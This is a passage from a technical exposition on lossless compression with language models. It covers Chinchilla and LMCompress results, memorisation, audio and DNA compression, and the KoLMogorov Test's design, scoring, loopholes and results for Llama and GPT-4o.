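Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, 140 times as much as each test set. Including the weights raises its compression rate on enwik9 from 0.083 to 140.083 and reverses the ranking. Without the weights, the model saves 147 megabytes more than LZMA2 on a gigabyte of Wikipedia, so it would have to compress about a terabyte of similar text before the savings matched the size of its weights.

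The small transformer trained on enwik8 has the best compression rate on enwik9 when the size of the weights is included. Its weights take up 6.4 megabytes, for a total rate of about 0.177. But enwik8 is the first tenth of enwik9, so the test data included the training data. On speech and images, the same network more than doubled the size of the data. The team also varied the size of these small models and found a best size for each amount of data, beyond which extra parameters added more bytes than they saved.

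Researchers disagree about whether a model's weights should count towards the compressed size, as *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) notes. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* leaves them out because their size becomes negligible when the model compresses enough data. The raw rate, which excludes the weights, is more informative for comparing how well two existing models predict, as long as neither has memorised the test data. *Information Capacity* (2025) proposes measuring a model's compression relative to the computation it needs.

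### Memorised text and dated tests

Memorisation improves a model's raw compression rate. If a model has memorised a passage and gives each of the next 20 tokens a probability of 0.99, encoding all 20 takes only 0.3 bits, whether the passage is a profound argument or a random list of names.

Overlap between training and test data is a serious problem for enwik9, a public file of Wikipedia text from 2006, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. Chinchilla compressed the file to 0.083 of its original size, or 0.66 bits per byte. That is 23 per cent less than nncp's 0.858, even though Chinchilla started afresh every 2,048 bytes. Some of that advantage must come from general knowledge of English and of the articles' subjects, but some may come from having seen the articles in training, and the compressed size doesn't show how much.

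In 2024 Yucheng Li and colleagues proposed compressing text dated after a model's training cutoff, the point at which its training data end. The compression rate on this text measures how well the model predicts material it cannot have memorised. Comparing it with the rate on older text gives only a rough estimate of how much memorisation helped, because new text mentions new people and events and may be harder to predict even for a model that memorised nothing.

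Greene followed this approach in July 2026 with three sizes of Qwen3. Two of the test texts, a sample of English news and Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, appeared about a year after the models' release. The third was James Joyce's novel *Finnegans Wake*, which Greene chose for its dense meaning. The figures are in bits per byte and don't count the size of the models' weights.

| Text | gzip | zstd | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
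|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News from 2026 | 3.03 | 2.47 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| *Magnifica humanitas* | 2.74 | 2.38 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| *Finnegans Wake* | 3.68 | 3.25 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.87 |

On the news text, the largest model needs a fifth as many bits as gzip, so the advantage of language models on English doesn't depend on having memorised the test file. The 0.60 and 0.56 figures are at or just below Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits per letter for people who knew the previous 100 letters, although those people were predicting a different text with far less context.

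Dated tests rule out memorisation of a new document as a whole, but a model may still have memorised older passages that the document reuses. Encyclicals usually quote scripture and earlier church documents, and news stories repeat background paragraphs and agency copy.

By contrast, the largest model needs three times as many bits for *Finnegans Wake* as for the news, even though Joyce published the novel in 1939 and it may well have been in the training data. The novel's invented words are hard to predict from ordinary English, and the model apparently hadn't memorized the book in detail.

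### Restoring the file

Many studies calculate the compressed size from the model's probabilities without decompressing a file. This is accurate enough for comparing models, but in a usable compressor such as nncp, small rounding differences between the encoder and decoder could make decoding fail.

SyFI's *Meet LLMc* (2025), from the University of Washington, presents a compressor that avoids the problem by storing ranks. If the actual next token was the model's third choice, the program stores a 3. This is the method of Shannon's second guessing experiment, with a language model as the identical twin. A rounding error that slightly changes the probabilities will usually leave their order intact, and LLMc also uses special numerical routines to keep the results stable. However, storing ranks discards some information about the probabilities, because first choices with probabilities of 0.99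 and 0.3 both become a 1.

LLMc is slower than conventional compressors and handles only natural language. Like Delétang and colleagues' models, it processes text in chunks, because the computation a transformer needs grows with the square of its input length.

### Small models that pay for their weights

In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could compress several kinds of data and still be small enough to save more bytes than its weights take up. They trained transformers of up to about 20 million parameters on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or a mixture. The models read raw bytes, so a tokenizer designed for text could not distort the results on audio.

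Each test set was one gigabyte from a source outside the training data: Reddit posts for text, celebrity portraits for images and LibriSpeech for audio. The rates below include the size of the model weights, except for nncp, which has no trained weights.

| Test data | gzip | LZMA2 | Best specialised format | nncp | Small pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.394 | 0.286 | none tested | 0.204 | 0.217 |
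| Audio | 0.813 | 0.699 | 0.538 (FLAC) | 0.509 | 0.487 |
| Images | 0.698 | 0.545 | 0.260 (JPEG-XL) | 0.281 | 0.285 |

The small models clearly beat gzip and LZMA2 and came close to nncp. The abstract also reports a win over JPEG-XL, a modern image format, but JPEG-XL did better in the detailed results. But the models were slow. The best text model took more than five days to compress the gigabyte of Reddit posts, while gzip took 102 seconds.

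The models learned very little that carried over from one kind of data to another. A model trained only on text did not beat the standard compressors on audio or images. Adding audio or images to the training set did not improve text compression either. Training on 33 gigabytes of text alone compressed text better than training on 82.5 gigabytes of text plus an equal amount of audio or image data. The size of the weights was not the cause of the poor transfer, because even the largest model's weights added only 0.04 to the compression rate.

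Training a transformer on text, then, doesn't by itself explain how Chinchilla could compress speech. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues suggest that small and very large models differ in kind. The large models' training text was also much more varied and included code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### A different model for each kind of data

*Understanding is Compression* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes LMCompress, a system that uses a model suited to each kind of data, on the theory that the better a model understands data, the better it will compress it. The final version, *Lossless data compression by large models*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. None of its compression rates include the size of the model weights.

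For speech, LMCompress uses bGPT, a model with 300 million parameters trained on the raw bytes of audio. It compressed LJSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings by one speaker, to a rate of 0.183. The rate was 0.413 for FLAC, 0.254 for OptimFROG, a slower and stronger audio compressor, and 0.246 for Delétang and colleagues' method, which the team also tested. That method took over three hours, while bGPT took under five minutes. On two other speech collections, bGPT's files were 21 and 37 per cent smaller than those from Delétang and colleagues' method.

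LMCompress's results for photographs depend heavily on the choice of model. With iGPT, a large model trained on images, it reached a rate of 0.146 on a standard set, less than half JPEG-XL's 0.312. With a version of bGPT trained on image bytes, the rate was 0.286, only 8 per cent lower than JPEG-XL's. Compression alone took nearly 13 hours with iGPT, compared with a minute and a half for JPEG-XL.

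Other researchers have adapted language models to compress photographs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Lossless Image Compression*, report that their method beats both conventional and neural image compressors. As *LUMI* (2026) explains, a text model needs some adaptation because it gives probabilities for the tokens in its vocabulary, while an image coder needs them for pixel values.

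For text, LMCompress uses Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, plus some extra training on the subject. The extra training made almost no difference on medical abstracts, where the rate went from 0.0908 to 0.0906, but it lowered the rate on legal texts from 0.0586 to 0.0490. The best conventional compressor in the test, zpaq, reached 0.251 on the medical abstracts and 0.159 on the legal texts. Both collections were public before Llama 3's release, so its rates may partly reflect memorisation, as Chinchilla's may on enwik9.

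A better model only brings the code length closer to the entropy, so the 2024 version is wrong to say that the method is "shattering the Shannon entropy upper bound". The supplement to the 2025 paper correctly derives the entropy plus two bits as the best code length that arithmetic coding can guarantee. LMCompress beats older compressors because the older ones modeled the data poorly.

### What a text model's success on audio shows

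Delétang and colleagues reduced their recordings to 8 bits per sample, which makes speech much easier to compress. In a 16-bit recording, each sample has a high byte that changes smoothly and a low byte that varies almost like noise, so dropping to 8 bits discards most of the noise. FLAC's rate on LibriSpeech was about 0.3 in their test but 0.54 in Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues' test, which kept all 16 bits.

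In *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, Long, Novack and Donahue (2026) repeated the experiment with audio at the quality people use. They compared FLAC with Llama 2 and with transformers of about 90 million parameters that they trained on audio. They report rates as the original size divided by the compressed size, and the rates below are converted from those.

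| Audio | FLAC | Llama 2 (7 billion) | Transformer trained on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits, 8-bit | 1.05 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Beethoven piano sonatas, 8-bit | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| LibriSpeech, 16-bit | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Commercial music, 16-bit | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Commercial music, 24-bit | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

At 16 and 24 bits, Llama 2 lost to FLAC on every collection. When the team reduced the 16-bit recordings to 8 bits, Llama 2 beat FLAC only on the spoken digits and a library of sound effects. That conflicts with Delétang and colleagues' result for 8-bit LibriSpeech, so the outcome evidently depends on how researchers prepare the audio and run FLAC. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was little better than the smaller one and often worse.

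Still, the 2023 result is evidence of some general ability to find patterns. Knowing English doesn't help predict a string of gibberish. Delétang and colleagues found that the compression rate improved as the model processed a chunk, although its weights never changed, so it was picking up patterns from the chunk itself. They considered it possible, but unlikely, that some web pages in the training data contained sound or images encoded as text. On random data, the largest Chinchilla model's rate was 1.008, as expected for data without patterns.

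The patterns may have been very simple. A sound wave sampled 16,000 times a second is usually smooth, so each sample tends to be close to the one before. FLAC exploits the same property by predicting each sample from a weighted sum of recent ones. A model could save many bits just by predicting that neighbouring characters in the string would have similar codes. It could hardly have used any knowledge of spoken language, since 0.13 seconds is too short for most words. When the team had Chinchilla continue a sound clip, the output typically began to repeat in a loop.

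Training on the right data also mattered much more than general ability. Long and colleagues' audio transformers beat Llama 2 on every collection with about one-eightieth as many parameters. Such small models should not have won so consistently if Llama 2's skill at finding patterns were nearly as general as the 2023 result suggested.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) makes this point in philosophical terms, arguing that "compression alone underdetermines what is understood". The simplest explanation for a text model's ability to compress audio is that audio signals are smooth, and nobody has shown that the results need a deeper one.

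### DNA and the two-bit baseline

A DNA sequence is a string of four bases, A, C, G and T. Two bits can distinguish four bases, so a program can store any sequence at 2 bits per base without modelling it. DNA files usually use one byte per letter, so this simple conversion already gives a compression rate of 0.25, which would be excellent for English. Bits per base is therefore a less misleading measure.

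gzip usually needs more than 2 bits per base, according to *DNA Lossless Differential Compression Algorithm based on Similarity of Genomic Sequence Database* (2011). The four bases occur with fairly similar frequencies, which leaves Huffman coding little to exploit. Repeats in DNA are also longer and rarer than those in text, and gzip can look back only a short way.

Specialised compressors do better by using facts about DNA. *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks* (Silva, Pratas and Pinho, 2020) presents GeCo3, which combines many small models much as PAQ does. Some of its models keep following an earlier copy of a sequence after a mutation has changed a letter. Others look for inverted repeats, copies from DNA's opposite strand that appear backwards, with A and T swapped and C and G swapped. A small neural network, which learns as it goes, mixes the predictions using the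 same log-odds transformation as PAQ.

GeCo3 compresses a human genome of about 3 billion bases to 561 megabytes, or 1.5 bits per base. It compresses the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, with about 4.6 million bases, to 1.09 megabytes, or 1.9 bits per base. Bacterial genomes compress less well because they are compact and have few repeats. GeCo3 compressed 7.7 per cent better overall than cmix, despite cmix's thousands of models, and ran about 100 times faster. At that margin, a sequence that takes GeCo3 1.6 bits per base would take cmix about 1.7.

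Newer DNA compressors use the same kinds of network as language models. *Benchmarking Traditional and Learning-Based Reference-Free Compressors for Long-Read Sequencing Data* (Ma, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes several, including GeneFormer, which is based on a transformer, and DeepGeCo, which combines a transformer that learns during compression with a recurrent network trained beforehand. Genomic language models predict the next base and are commonly scored by perplexity, whose base-2 logarithm gives bits per base. Random guessing gives a perplexity of 4, or 2 bits per base. To beat GeCo3's 1.5 bits on human DNA, a model would need a perplexity below about 2.8 on sequences outside its training data.

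The gains are small partly because the rules of biology leave DNA sequences a lot of freedom to vary. In DNA that codes for a protein, each group of three bases, or codon, specifies one amino acid. *Empirical Lossless Compression Bound of a Data Sequence* (2023) tests several models on a coding sequence of 2,907 bases, which takes 5,814 bits at 2 bits per base. Most of the models saved almost nothing. The best one divided the sequence into its actual codons and needed 5,278 bits, or 1.82 per base, a saving of 9 per cent. A model that divides the sequence into threes but starts at the wrong base misses the codon pattern.

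The other main source of savings is copied DNA, though mutations gradually make the copies less alike. A compressor can save far more when it has a close relative's genome for comparison. Given the human genome as a reference, GeCo3 compresses the chimpanzee's to 0.28 bits per base. Silva and colleagues note that another compressor can reduce a human genome to about 4 megabytes, or roughly 0.01 bits per base, by comparing it with a reference. The result is so small because nearly all the information in one person's genome is already in another's.

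Memorisation is an even greater danger for DNA than for text. A genomic language model trained on human genomes may have stored long stretches of them in its weights, and any other human genome would then seem highly compressible. Yoran and colleagues take the DNA for the KoLMogorov Test from GRCh38, the public human reference genome, which many such models could have memorised. But the test requires a model to write a program that runs without the model, and every base copied into that program adds to its length.

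## The KoLMogorov Test of 2025: writing the shortest program for real data

Yoran and colleagues, of Meta and Tel Aviv University, presented the KoLMogorov Test in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A language model receives a sequence of bytes, written as a list of numbers from 0 to 255, and must write the shortest program it can to output that list. The length of any program that succeeds is an upper bound on the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, so a shorter program gives a tighter bound.

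The team prompted general-purpose models to look for patterns and write a concise Python program, which had to store its result in a variable called `output`. A script then runs the program and compares the result with the original numbers. The program fails if even one number is wrong or if it runs for more than five seconds. The time limit stops programs that would run forever, but it also rules out short programs that need a long calculation.

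### Programs compared with next-token prediction

The paper's opening example is a sequence of 74 bytes, or 592 bits. It begins with 22 numbers that have no evident pattern. Three runs follow, rising in steps of 3, 1 and 5, and the sequence ends by repeating seven of the first 22 numbers. gzip cannot shorten it. A language model combined with an arithmetic coder compresses it to 416 bits. A program that produces the sequence takes 320 bits under the team's rule for counting a program's bits.

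The language model uses some bits on every number. The first takes 11.8 bits, more than the raw byte, because the model gives it a probability of 0.00028, worse than a blind guess among 256 values. At the end of the run that rises by 3, the model still gives the correct number a probability of only about 0.25, which takes 2 bits. The next number starts a new run and takes 11 bits. The model does much better on the repeated numbers, the last of which takes 0.04 bits. The program produces the whole 22-number run that rises by 3 with one 24-bit instruction.

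Next-token prediction has the advantage when data follow tendencies instead of exact rules. In a text about the American Civil War, "Davis" is a likely word after "Jefferson", so a language model can encode it in very few bits. A program contains no such information unless someone writes it in. It could include a small predictive model and an arithmetic decoder, as the Hutter Prize winners do, but these would take up far more space than they could save on a short passage.

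The two methods also need different decoders. The team's next-token baseline uses a model with 1.5 billion parameters, or about 3 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the decoder would need all of them to restore one megabyte of data. To restore data from a program, the decoder needs Python and a way to unpack the program's text, but it doesn't need the language model that wrote the program.

### Speech, Wikipedia and the human genome

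The real data come from LibriSpeech, enwik9 and GRCh38, the human reference genome. The team prepared the speech in three ways, which made five kinds of data in total, and took about one megabyte of each. In the main experiments, it cut the data into pieces of at most 128 numbers, and the model wrote a separate program for each piece.

| Data | How the data become numbers | What 128 numbers cover |
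|---|---|---|
| Speech, 16-bit | two bytes per sample | 4 milliseconds |
| Speech, 8-bit | one byte per sample | 8 milliseconds |
| Speech, MFCC | 20 rounded coefficients per time step | about six time steps |
| Text | one number per byte | about 20 words |
| DNA | one of eight symbols per base | 128 bases |

The 16-bit version preserves the recording exactly, alternating smooth high bytes with noisy low bytes, while the 8-bit version discards most of the noise. In both, small negative values appear as large numbers because a byte has no minus sign, so −1 becomes 255. One 8-bit example in the paper contains the numbers 252, 254, 255, 0, 1, 1, 3, 5, which represent a steadily rising wave despite the apparent drop from 255 to 0.

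Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) summarise how a sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies. The team rounded each coefficient to a whole number and kept only its remainder after division by 256. Nobody can turn the result back into sound. The compression is lossless because a program must reproduce these numbers exactly, but the program compresses only a summary of the speech.

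The model receives text as character codes, so a passage that starts with a space and the word "forces" begins 32, 102, 111, 114, 99, 101, 115. Yoran and colleagues chose decimal numbers so that models could find mathematical patterns. With English text, a model has to translate the codes before it can recognise the words.

The DNA uses eight symbols because the genome file has capital and lower-case versions of A, C, G and T, with lower case marking repeats and other simple regions. Eight symbols need three bits each, and the team evidently measured the original size this way, since it got about 20,000 pieces from a megabyte of DNA and about 7,800 from a megabyte of text. On this measure, storing each base in two bits, which requires no modelling, already gives a compression rate of 0.67, not counting the bits needed to record case.

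The models of the time made fewer mistakes on short pieces, but short pieces can't be compressed much. A program for one piece can't use anything from the previous piece, so a pattern that recurs throughout a recording has to be described again every few milliseconds.

### The synthetic sequences

Nobody knows the shortest program for a piece of speech or DNA, so there are no correct answers to train a model on. The team therefore created a sixth kind of data by generating random programs and running them, so that each sequence comes with a program that produces it. Mahoney's benchmark of random Turing machines used a similar method, but to test conventional compressors.

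The programs are written in a small language designed for building sequences. Each line calls one function and names the result so later lines can use it.

| Type of function | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator | starts a sequence from a range, a repeated number or a fixed list | range from 3 to 6 gives 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Modifier | changes a sequence, for instance by reversing it or adding a constant | running totals of 1, 2, 3 give 1, 3, 6 |
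| Filter | keeps only some of the numbers | even numbers of 3, 4, 5, 6 give 4, 6 |
| Merger | combines two sequences | interleaving 1, 2 with 8, 9 gives 1, 8, 2, 9 |

The generator first picks one to five initiators. If it picks a fixed list, it fills the list with 5 to 25 random numbers. It then applies modifiers and filters at random, for example with a 40 per cent chance of applying a non-mathematical modifier such as reversal. Finally, it joins the results until it has used them all, placing them end to end 80 per cent of the time and interleaving them the other 20 per cent. The sequences average 76 bytes in length.

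The team generated a million program-sequence pairs for training and a separate megabyte of sequences for testing. It removed the test sequences from the training data. If two programs produced the same sequence, it kept the shorter one. The remaining program may still not be the shortest possible, since the generator may never have produced a shorter one.

Yoran and colleagues wanted the generator to be complete, meaning that every sequence has some chance of appearing, and to favour short programs. It is complete only within limits, because five lists of 25 numbers contain at most 125 random numbers, fewer than one full piece of real data. The language also has no recursion and cannot express everything that Python can. A model trained on these programs learns to look for ranges, repeats and interleaved lists, which may be rare in speech or DNA.

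### The program prior and a worked example

To assign bits to programs in the small language, the team used a uniform prior, which treats all functions as equally likely on every line and all permitted arguments as equally likely too:

bits for a line = log₂(number of functions + 1) + bits for its arguments

The extra 1 is for the instruction to stop and output a sequence. A number from 0 to 255 takes 8 bits, and a reference to an earlier line takes the logarithm of the number of lines available.

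One of the paper's synthetic sequences has 76 numbers, which take 608 bits in raw form. It starts with the numbers from 196 to 213, followed by seven 80s, five 26s and 15 numbers with no evident pattern. Then come the numbers from 178 to 201 and another seven 80s. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 wrote a correct Python program for it. The same program can be translated into the small language to count how many bits each line takes.

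The paper doesn't give every value needed for this, so the calculation below makes four assumptions:

- Choosing a function takes 5 bits. This fits the opening example, where a list of 22 numbers takes 181 bits, or 22 × 8 + 5.
- A repeat count takes 5 bits, which allows for up to 32 repeats.
- Each join combines two sequences and takes 5 bits plus two references to earlier lines.
- The program outputs its last line, so the final instruction takes only the 5 bits for choosing it.

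| Line | Bits |
|---|---|
| a = range from 196 to 213 | 5 + 16 = 21 |
| b = 80, repeated 7 times | 5 + 8 + 5 = 18 |
| c = 26, repeated 5 times | 5 + 8 + 5 = 18 |
| d = list of 15 numbers | 5 + 15 × 8 = 125 |
| e = range from 178 to 201 | 5 + 16 = 21 |
| five joins, in the order a, b, c, d, e, b | 52.8 |
| stop and output | 5 |
| Total | 260.8 |

The five joins have 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 earlier lines available, so the first takes 5 + 2 × log₂ 5 = 9.6 bits and the last takes 11.3. As a check, the same assumptions give 46.4 bits for joining the five parts of the opening example and stopping, close to the paper's figure of 47.

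The program takes about 261 bits, or 43 per cent of the raw size. Nearly half of those bits encode the list of 15 numbers, which the language can only copy. The other 61 numbers would take 488 bits in raw form, but the program uses 136 bits to produce them and put everything in order. If repeat counts took 7 bits instead of 5, the total would rise by only 4 bits.

The Python version is much longer. Even without spaces, it has 123 characters, or 984 bits as plain text, which is more than the data. The 15 patternless numbers alone take up 53 characters, because Python writes each digit as a character and also needs commas and brackets. For Python programs, Yoran and colleagues used gzip as the prior, so a program's length is its size after gzip compression. gzip was not designed for short Python programs, and they suggest that a small language model trained on programs might encode them better.

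The uniform prior therefore has a considerable advantage on the synthetic data, because its functions generated the sequences and every pattern in them has a short encoding. It would not have this advantage on real data.

### Accuracy, precision and compression rate

The test has three measures. Let x be the original sequence and ρ the program that the model writes. Let y be ρ if ρ outputs x exactly, and x otherwise, so a failed program counts as no longer than the uncompressed data. L is length in bits.

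accuracy = number of correct programs / number of sequences

compression rate = (1 + L(y)) / L(x)

precision = L(ρ) / L(x after gzip), for correct programs only

The extra bit in the compression rate indicates whether a program or the raw sequence follows. For the 76-byte example, the rate is 262/608, or 0.43. If the program had failed, the rate would have been 609/608, or just over 1. A model that achieved the same rate on 60 per cent of such sequences and failed on the others would average 0.6 × 0.43 + 0.4 × 1.00, or about 0.66.

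Precision divides the program's length by the length of gzip's version of the same data, so a value below 1 means the program is shorter. The name is slightly misleading because lower precision is better. The measure excludes failures, so a model that succeeded only on very easy sequences could have excellent precision.

Accuracy has the opposite weakness, because a program that contains the whole list and prints it is correct but compresses nothing. In Python, such a program is usually longer than the data. The formula for y would still use it, because y depends only on whether the program is correct. A practical compressor would store the raw sequence whenever it was shorter than the program.

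The paper is not entirely clear about the fallback. In the paper, a baseline that always returns the input scores 1 on all three measures. If gzip compresses that copy, its precision is 1 but its compression rate is the same as gzip's. If the copy stays raw, its compression rate is about 1 but its precision is usually not 1.

### The leaderboard's rules

The task on the public leaderboard by Yoran and colleagues differs somewhat from the one in the paper. Entrants may still split the data into pieces, as in the paper, but the organisers recommend a single program for the whole file. The leaderboard has one-megabyte files for all six kinds of data, and one-gigabyte files for text and DNA. An entry consists of the encoded programs, a decoder that turns them back into Python, and a file of results.

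Entrants may invent their own language and prior, and the decoder may contain a library of helper functions. The decoder's size counts towards the compressed size, and the scoring script reports the rate with and without it. But for the one-megabyte files, the organisers treat the decoder's size as negligible if it is under 100 kilobytes and doesn't grow with the length of the data. Results for the one-gigabyte files must always include the decoder's size.

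Counting the decoder raises the compression rate of the leaderboard's own toy entry from 8 to 22.75. The entry encodes a sequence of eight bytes with a 64-byte program and a 118-byte decoder.

Python and its standard library do not count towards a program's length. Programs may not access the internet, import arbitrary modules or use advanced features of the language. The only existing compression method they may use is gzip. The organisers suggest that entrants could write programs in lambda calculus, a minimal programming language whose interpreter is small enough to include in the decoder. This would remove most of the dependence on Python.

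### Ways to improve the score without finding patterns

According to Yoran and colleagues, the compression metric "cannot be gamed". This is true of correctness, because running a program shows whether it reproduces the data.

The length of the program is easier to manipulate, because it doesn't include everything the decoder uses. Python's standard library, for instance, contains the names of the months and a table of HTML character codes, both of which occur in Wikipedia. A program that could get them from the library would not have to spell them out. The leaderboard restricts imports to prevent this, but the restrictions depend on the organisers anticipating what entrants might use.

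The allowance for the decoder is a bigger loophole. On a one-megabyte file, 100 kilobytes is a tenth of the data, so an entrant could copy that much of the file into the decoder without it being counted. The organisers would presumably reject such an obvious trick, but a word list would be harder to object to. On the first megabyte of Wikipedia, starlit's dictionary saved far less than its own size, but on the leaderboard's one-megabyte text file a dictionary of that size could go uncounted, and the entrant would keep the whole saving. Counting the decoder in the reported rate solves the problem, and on a one-gigabyte file 100 kilobytes hardly matters.

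The compressed size also excludes the weights of the model that writes the programs. This is easier to defend because the decoder doesn't need them, just as it doesn't need the programmer who wrote a Hutter Prize entry. But the weights affect how we interpret a score, as does the fact that the leaderboard doesn't limit the model's size, the computing it uses or the number of programs it tries. A weak model that made a thousand attempts at each sequence and kept the shortest correct program could beat a stronger model that made one attempt.

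Leaving the model's weights out of the compressed size is a more serious problem for the next-token baseline, because its decoder needs them. Yoran and colleagues leave them out there too, and acknowledge that this makes the baseline look better than it is. When a code-generating model loses to this baseline on a small file, its program may therefore still be the only usable compression of that file.

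### Public data and memorised answers

Yoran and colleagues consider contamination highly unlikely, because models will have trained on few programs paired with the sequences they produce. But many models have probably trained on some of the sequences themselves, since enwik9, LibriSpeech and the reference genome are all public.

Memorising the data helps much less on this test than in next-token prediction, because a program that prints a Wikipedia passage has to contain its words in some form. Recognising a passage could still improve a model's accuracy by making copying mistakes less likely, but it would improve the compression rate only if the program were shorter than the raw data.

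Memorised programs would be more of a problem. The test pieces are fixed and public, and there are only about 60,000 of them. A developer could use as much computing as necessary to find a short program for each one, then train a model on the results. Yoran and colleagues concede in a footnote that models trained on synthetic data or by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) could well rely on memorisation. Their programs would still compress the data, but the score would no longer measure how well the model finds patterns in unfamiliar data. New recordings or newly written text would restore the test's value, and they are easy to obtain because the test needs no answer key.

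### Saturation and longer files

The third claim is that the test "by definition cannot saturate", because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity. The theory supports a weaker claim, that nobody can generally prove a program is the shortest one for a sequence. A model may well find the shortest program anyway, so scores on a fixed set of sequences could stop improving without anyone knowing whether the models had reached the limit or had all missed the same patterns.

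Accuracy can saturate, since it cannot exceed 100 per cent. The team also has a good estimate of the best possible compression for the synthetic set, because it knows a program for every sequence. Once a model reliably found programs as short as those, the set could measure little further improvement.

The shortest program for a piece of real data may be almost as long as the data itself. A 128-byte piece takes 1,024 bits, and a program's instructions use some of those bits before it saves any. If the piece has no exact regularity, such as a range or a repeat, the shortest program may just be a copy of the data. Even a perfect model would compress such pieces poorly, so a poor score can reflect the length of the pieces as well as the weakness of the model.

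Yoran and colleagues propose using longer sequences to deal with saturation. This would also spread the bits needed for a program's instructions over more data.

Iachnyk, Stoian and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for Synthesized Data Compression*, set AI agents a similar task on files of 19 to 100 megabytes. The agents, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had to write a compressor and decompressor for one dataset, such as system logs or Python code. As in the KoLMogorov Test, the score included the decompression program, and decoding did not need the language model. But the agents could run their code, see how large the result was, and try again, and they were given target figures to beat. Unless explicitly told to overfit to the data, they often tried to design a general-purpose compressor, which is much harder.

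Some of the rules they found resemble those in the synthetic language. In a column of database identifiers, an agent noticed that the first part of every identifier was a fixed starting value plus a multiple of a fixed step, so the compressed file only had to store the number of steps for that part. Another rule used the structure of Python. The decompressor restores the text of each line first, then uses the end of the previous line, the type of statement and the previous indentation to help decode the line's indentation. This saves space because the line after one ending in a colon is usually indented further.

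On the logs, code, reviews and database queries, the most compact of these programs produced results 7 to 47 per cent smaller than the best conventional compressor tested did. Iachnyk and colleagues counted the size of the decompressor only for the agents' programs, which put the agents at a slight disadvantage. However, they compared these programs with fast, widely used compressors such as XZ and Brotli, but not with PAQ or cmix, which compress text much further.

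## How code-writing models did against gzip

Yoran and colleagues ran the KoLMogorov Test on models from 2024. They prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 in three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and tried o1-mini, an early reasoning model, on a smaller sample. They also trained two models, both called SeqCoder, on the synthetic sequences. The prompted models often failed to reproduce the data, and when they succeeded, their programs were on average longer than gzip's output. SeqCoder beat gzip on synthetic data but failed on nearly all the real data.

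### Accuracy and precision of the prompted models

The table gives the results for the largest Llama and GPT-4o on pieces of at most 128 numbers. A precision above 1 means the correct programs were longer than gzip's version of the data.

| Data | Llama 405B, accuracy | Llama 405B, precision | GPT-4o, accuracy | GPT-4o, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 16-bit | 35.6% | 1.66 | 69.5% | 1.34 |
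| Speech, 8-bit | 15.0% | 1.66 | 36.4% | 1.43 |
| Speech, MFCC | 29.6% | 1.58 | 83.8% | 1.33 |
| DNA | 24.8% | 2.06 | 50.3% | 1.73 |
| Text | 6.5% | 3.17 | 54.2% | 1.94 |
| Synthetic | 33.3% | 2.18 | 44.7% | 1.65 |

Larger models generally did better. Averaged over the six kinds of data, accuracy was 5 per cent for the smallest Llama, 17 per cent for the middle one and 24 per cent for the largest, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-4o. On text, though, the middle Llama got 9.6 per cent right and the largest only 6.5 per cent.

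GPT-4o failed on 41 per cent of the real pieces and 55 per cent of the synthetic ones. The paper's introduction gives the model's failure rate on synthetic data as 45 per cent, but that is roughly its success rate.

Many programs crashed or ran out of time without giving an answer. Only 27 per cent of the smallest Llama's programs finished within five seconds without an error, compared with 77 per cent for the largest Llama and 90 per cent for GPT-4o.

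### Most correct programs were copies

A program can be correct without using any pattern in the data. To see how often this happened, the team read 25 correct programs for each kind of data from both GPT-4o and the largest Llama. On real data, more than 95 per cent simply repeated the input, including all of GPT-4o's sampled programs for MFCCs, DNA and text. On synthetic data, only 20 per cent did.

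Accuracy therefore greatly overstates how often the models found a pattern. GPT-4o wrote correct programs for 36.4 per cent of the 8-bit speech, but 24 of the 25 correct programs that the team read just copied the data. If that sample is typical, GPT-4o found a usable pattern in about 1.5 per cent of the pieces. The same calculation gives about 36 per cent for synthetic data, although GPT-4o's accuracy there was lower than on most of the real data.

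On real data, accuracy mostly measures whether a model can copy 128 numbers without error. This may explain why GPT-4o did best on MFCCs and 16-bit speech, which gzip can hardly compress, and worst on 8-bit speech, which gzip compresses well. Quiet stretches of 8-bit speech contain long runs of nearly equal numbers, such as 253, 253, 254, 254, 255, and it is easy to skip or repeat a number when copying them.

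### Why the programs were longer than gzip's output

A program that copies the data must contain all of it, with every digit and comma written out, plus the surrounding Python. Even with an efficient encoding, the three digits of a number such as 253 take about 10 bits if all ten digits are equally common, compared with 8 bits in the raw data. gzip can shorten repeated strings in the program, but this rarely removes all the extra length.

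The loss is greatest for text and DNA. gzip compresses a megabyte of either to only two or three bits per symbol, so the extra punctuation is large by comparison. For 16-bit speech and MFCCs, gzip uses over seven bits per number, and GPT-4o's programs came closest to its length on these.

Some copies were also needlessly elaborate. In one example, the largest Llama stored the number 250 under the name `a`, split the rest of a piece of 8-bit speech into several lists, and joined them with six separate commands. Writing `a` instead of 250 saved two characters per use, but the extra commands added far more. Yoran and colleagues attribute part of the poor precision to gzip, which is not well suited to compressing Python. A better program prior would help, but even a perfect one could not make a copy of patternless numbers shorter than the numbers themselves.

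### The commonest errors

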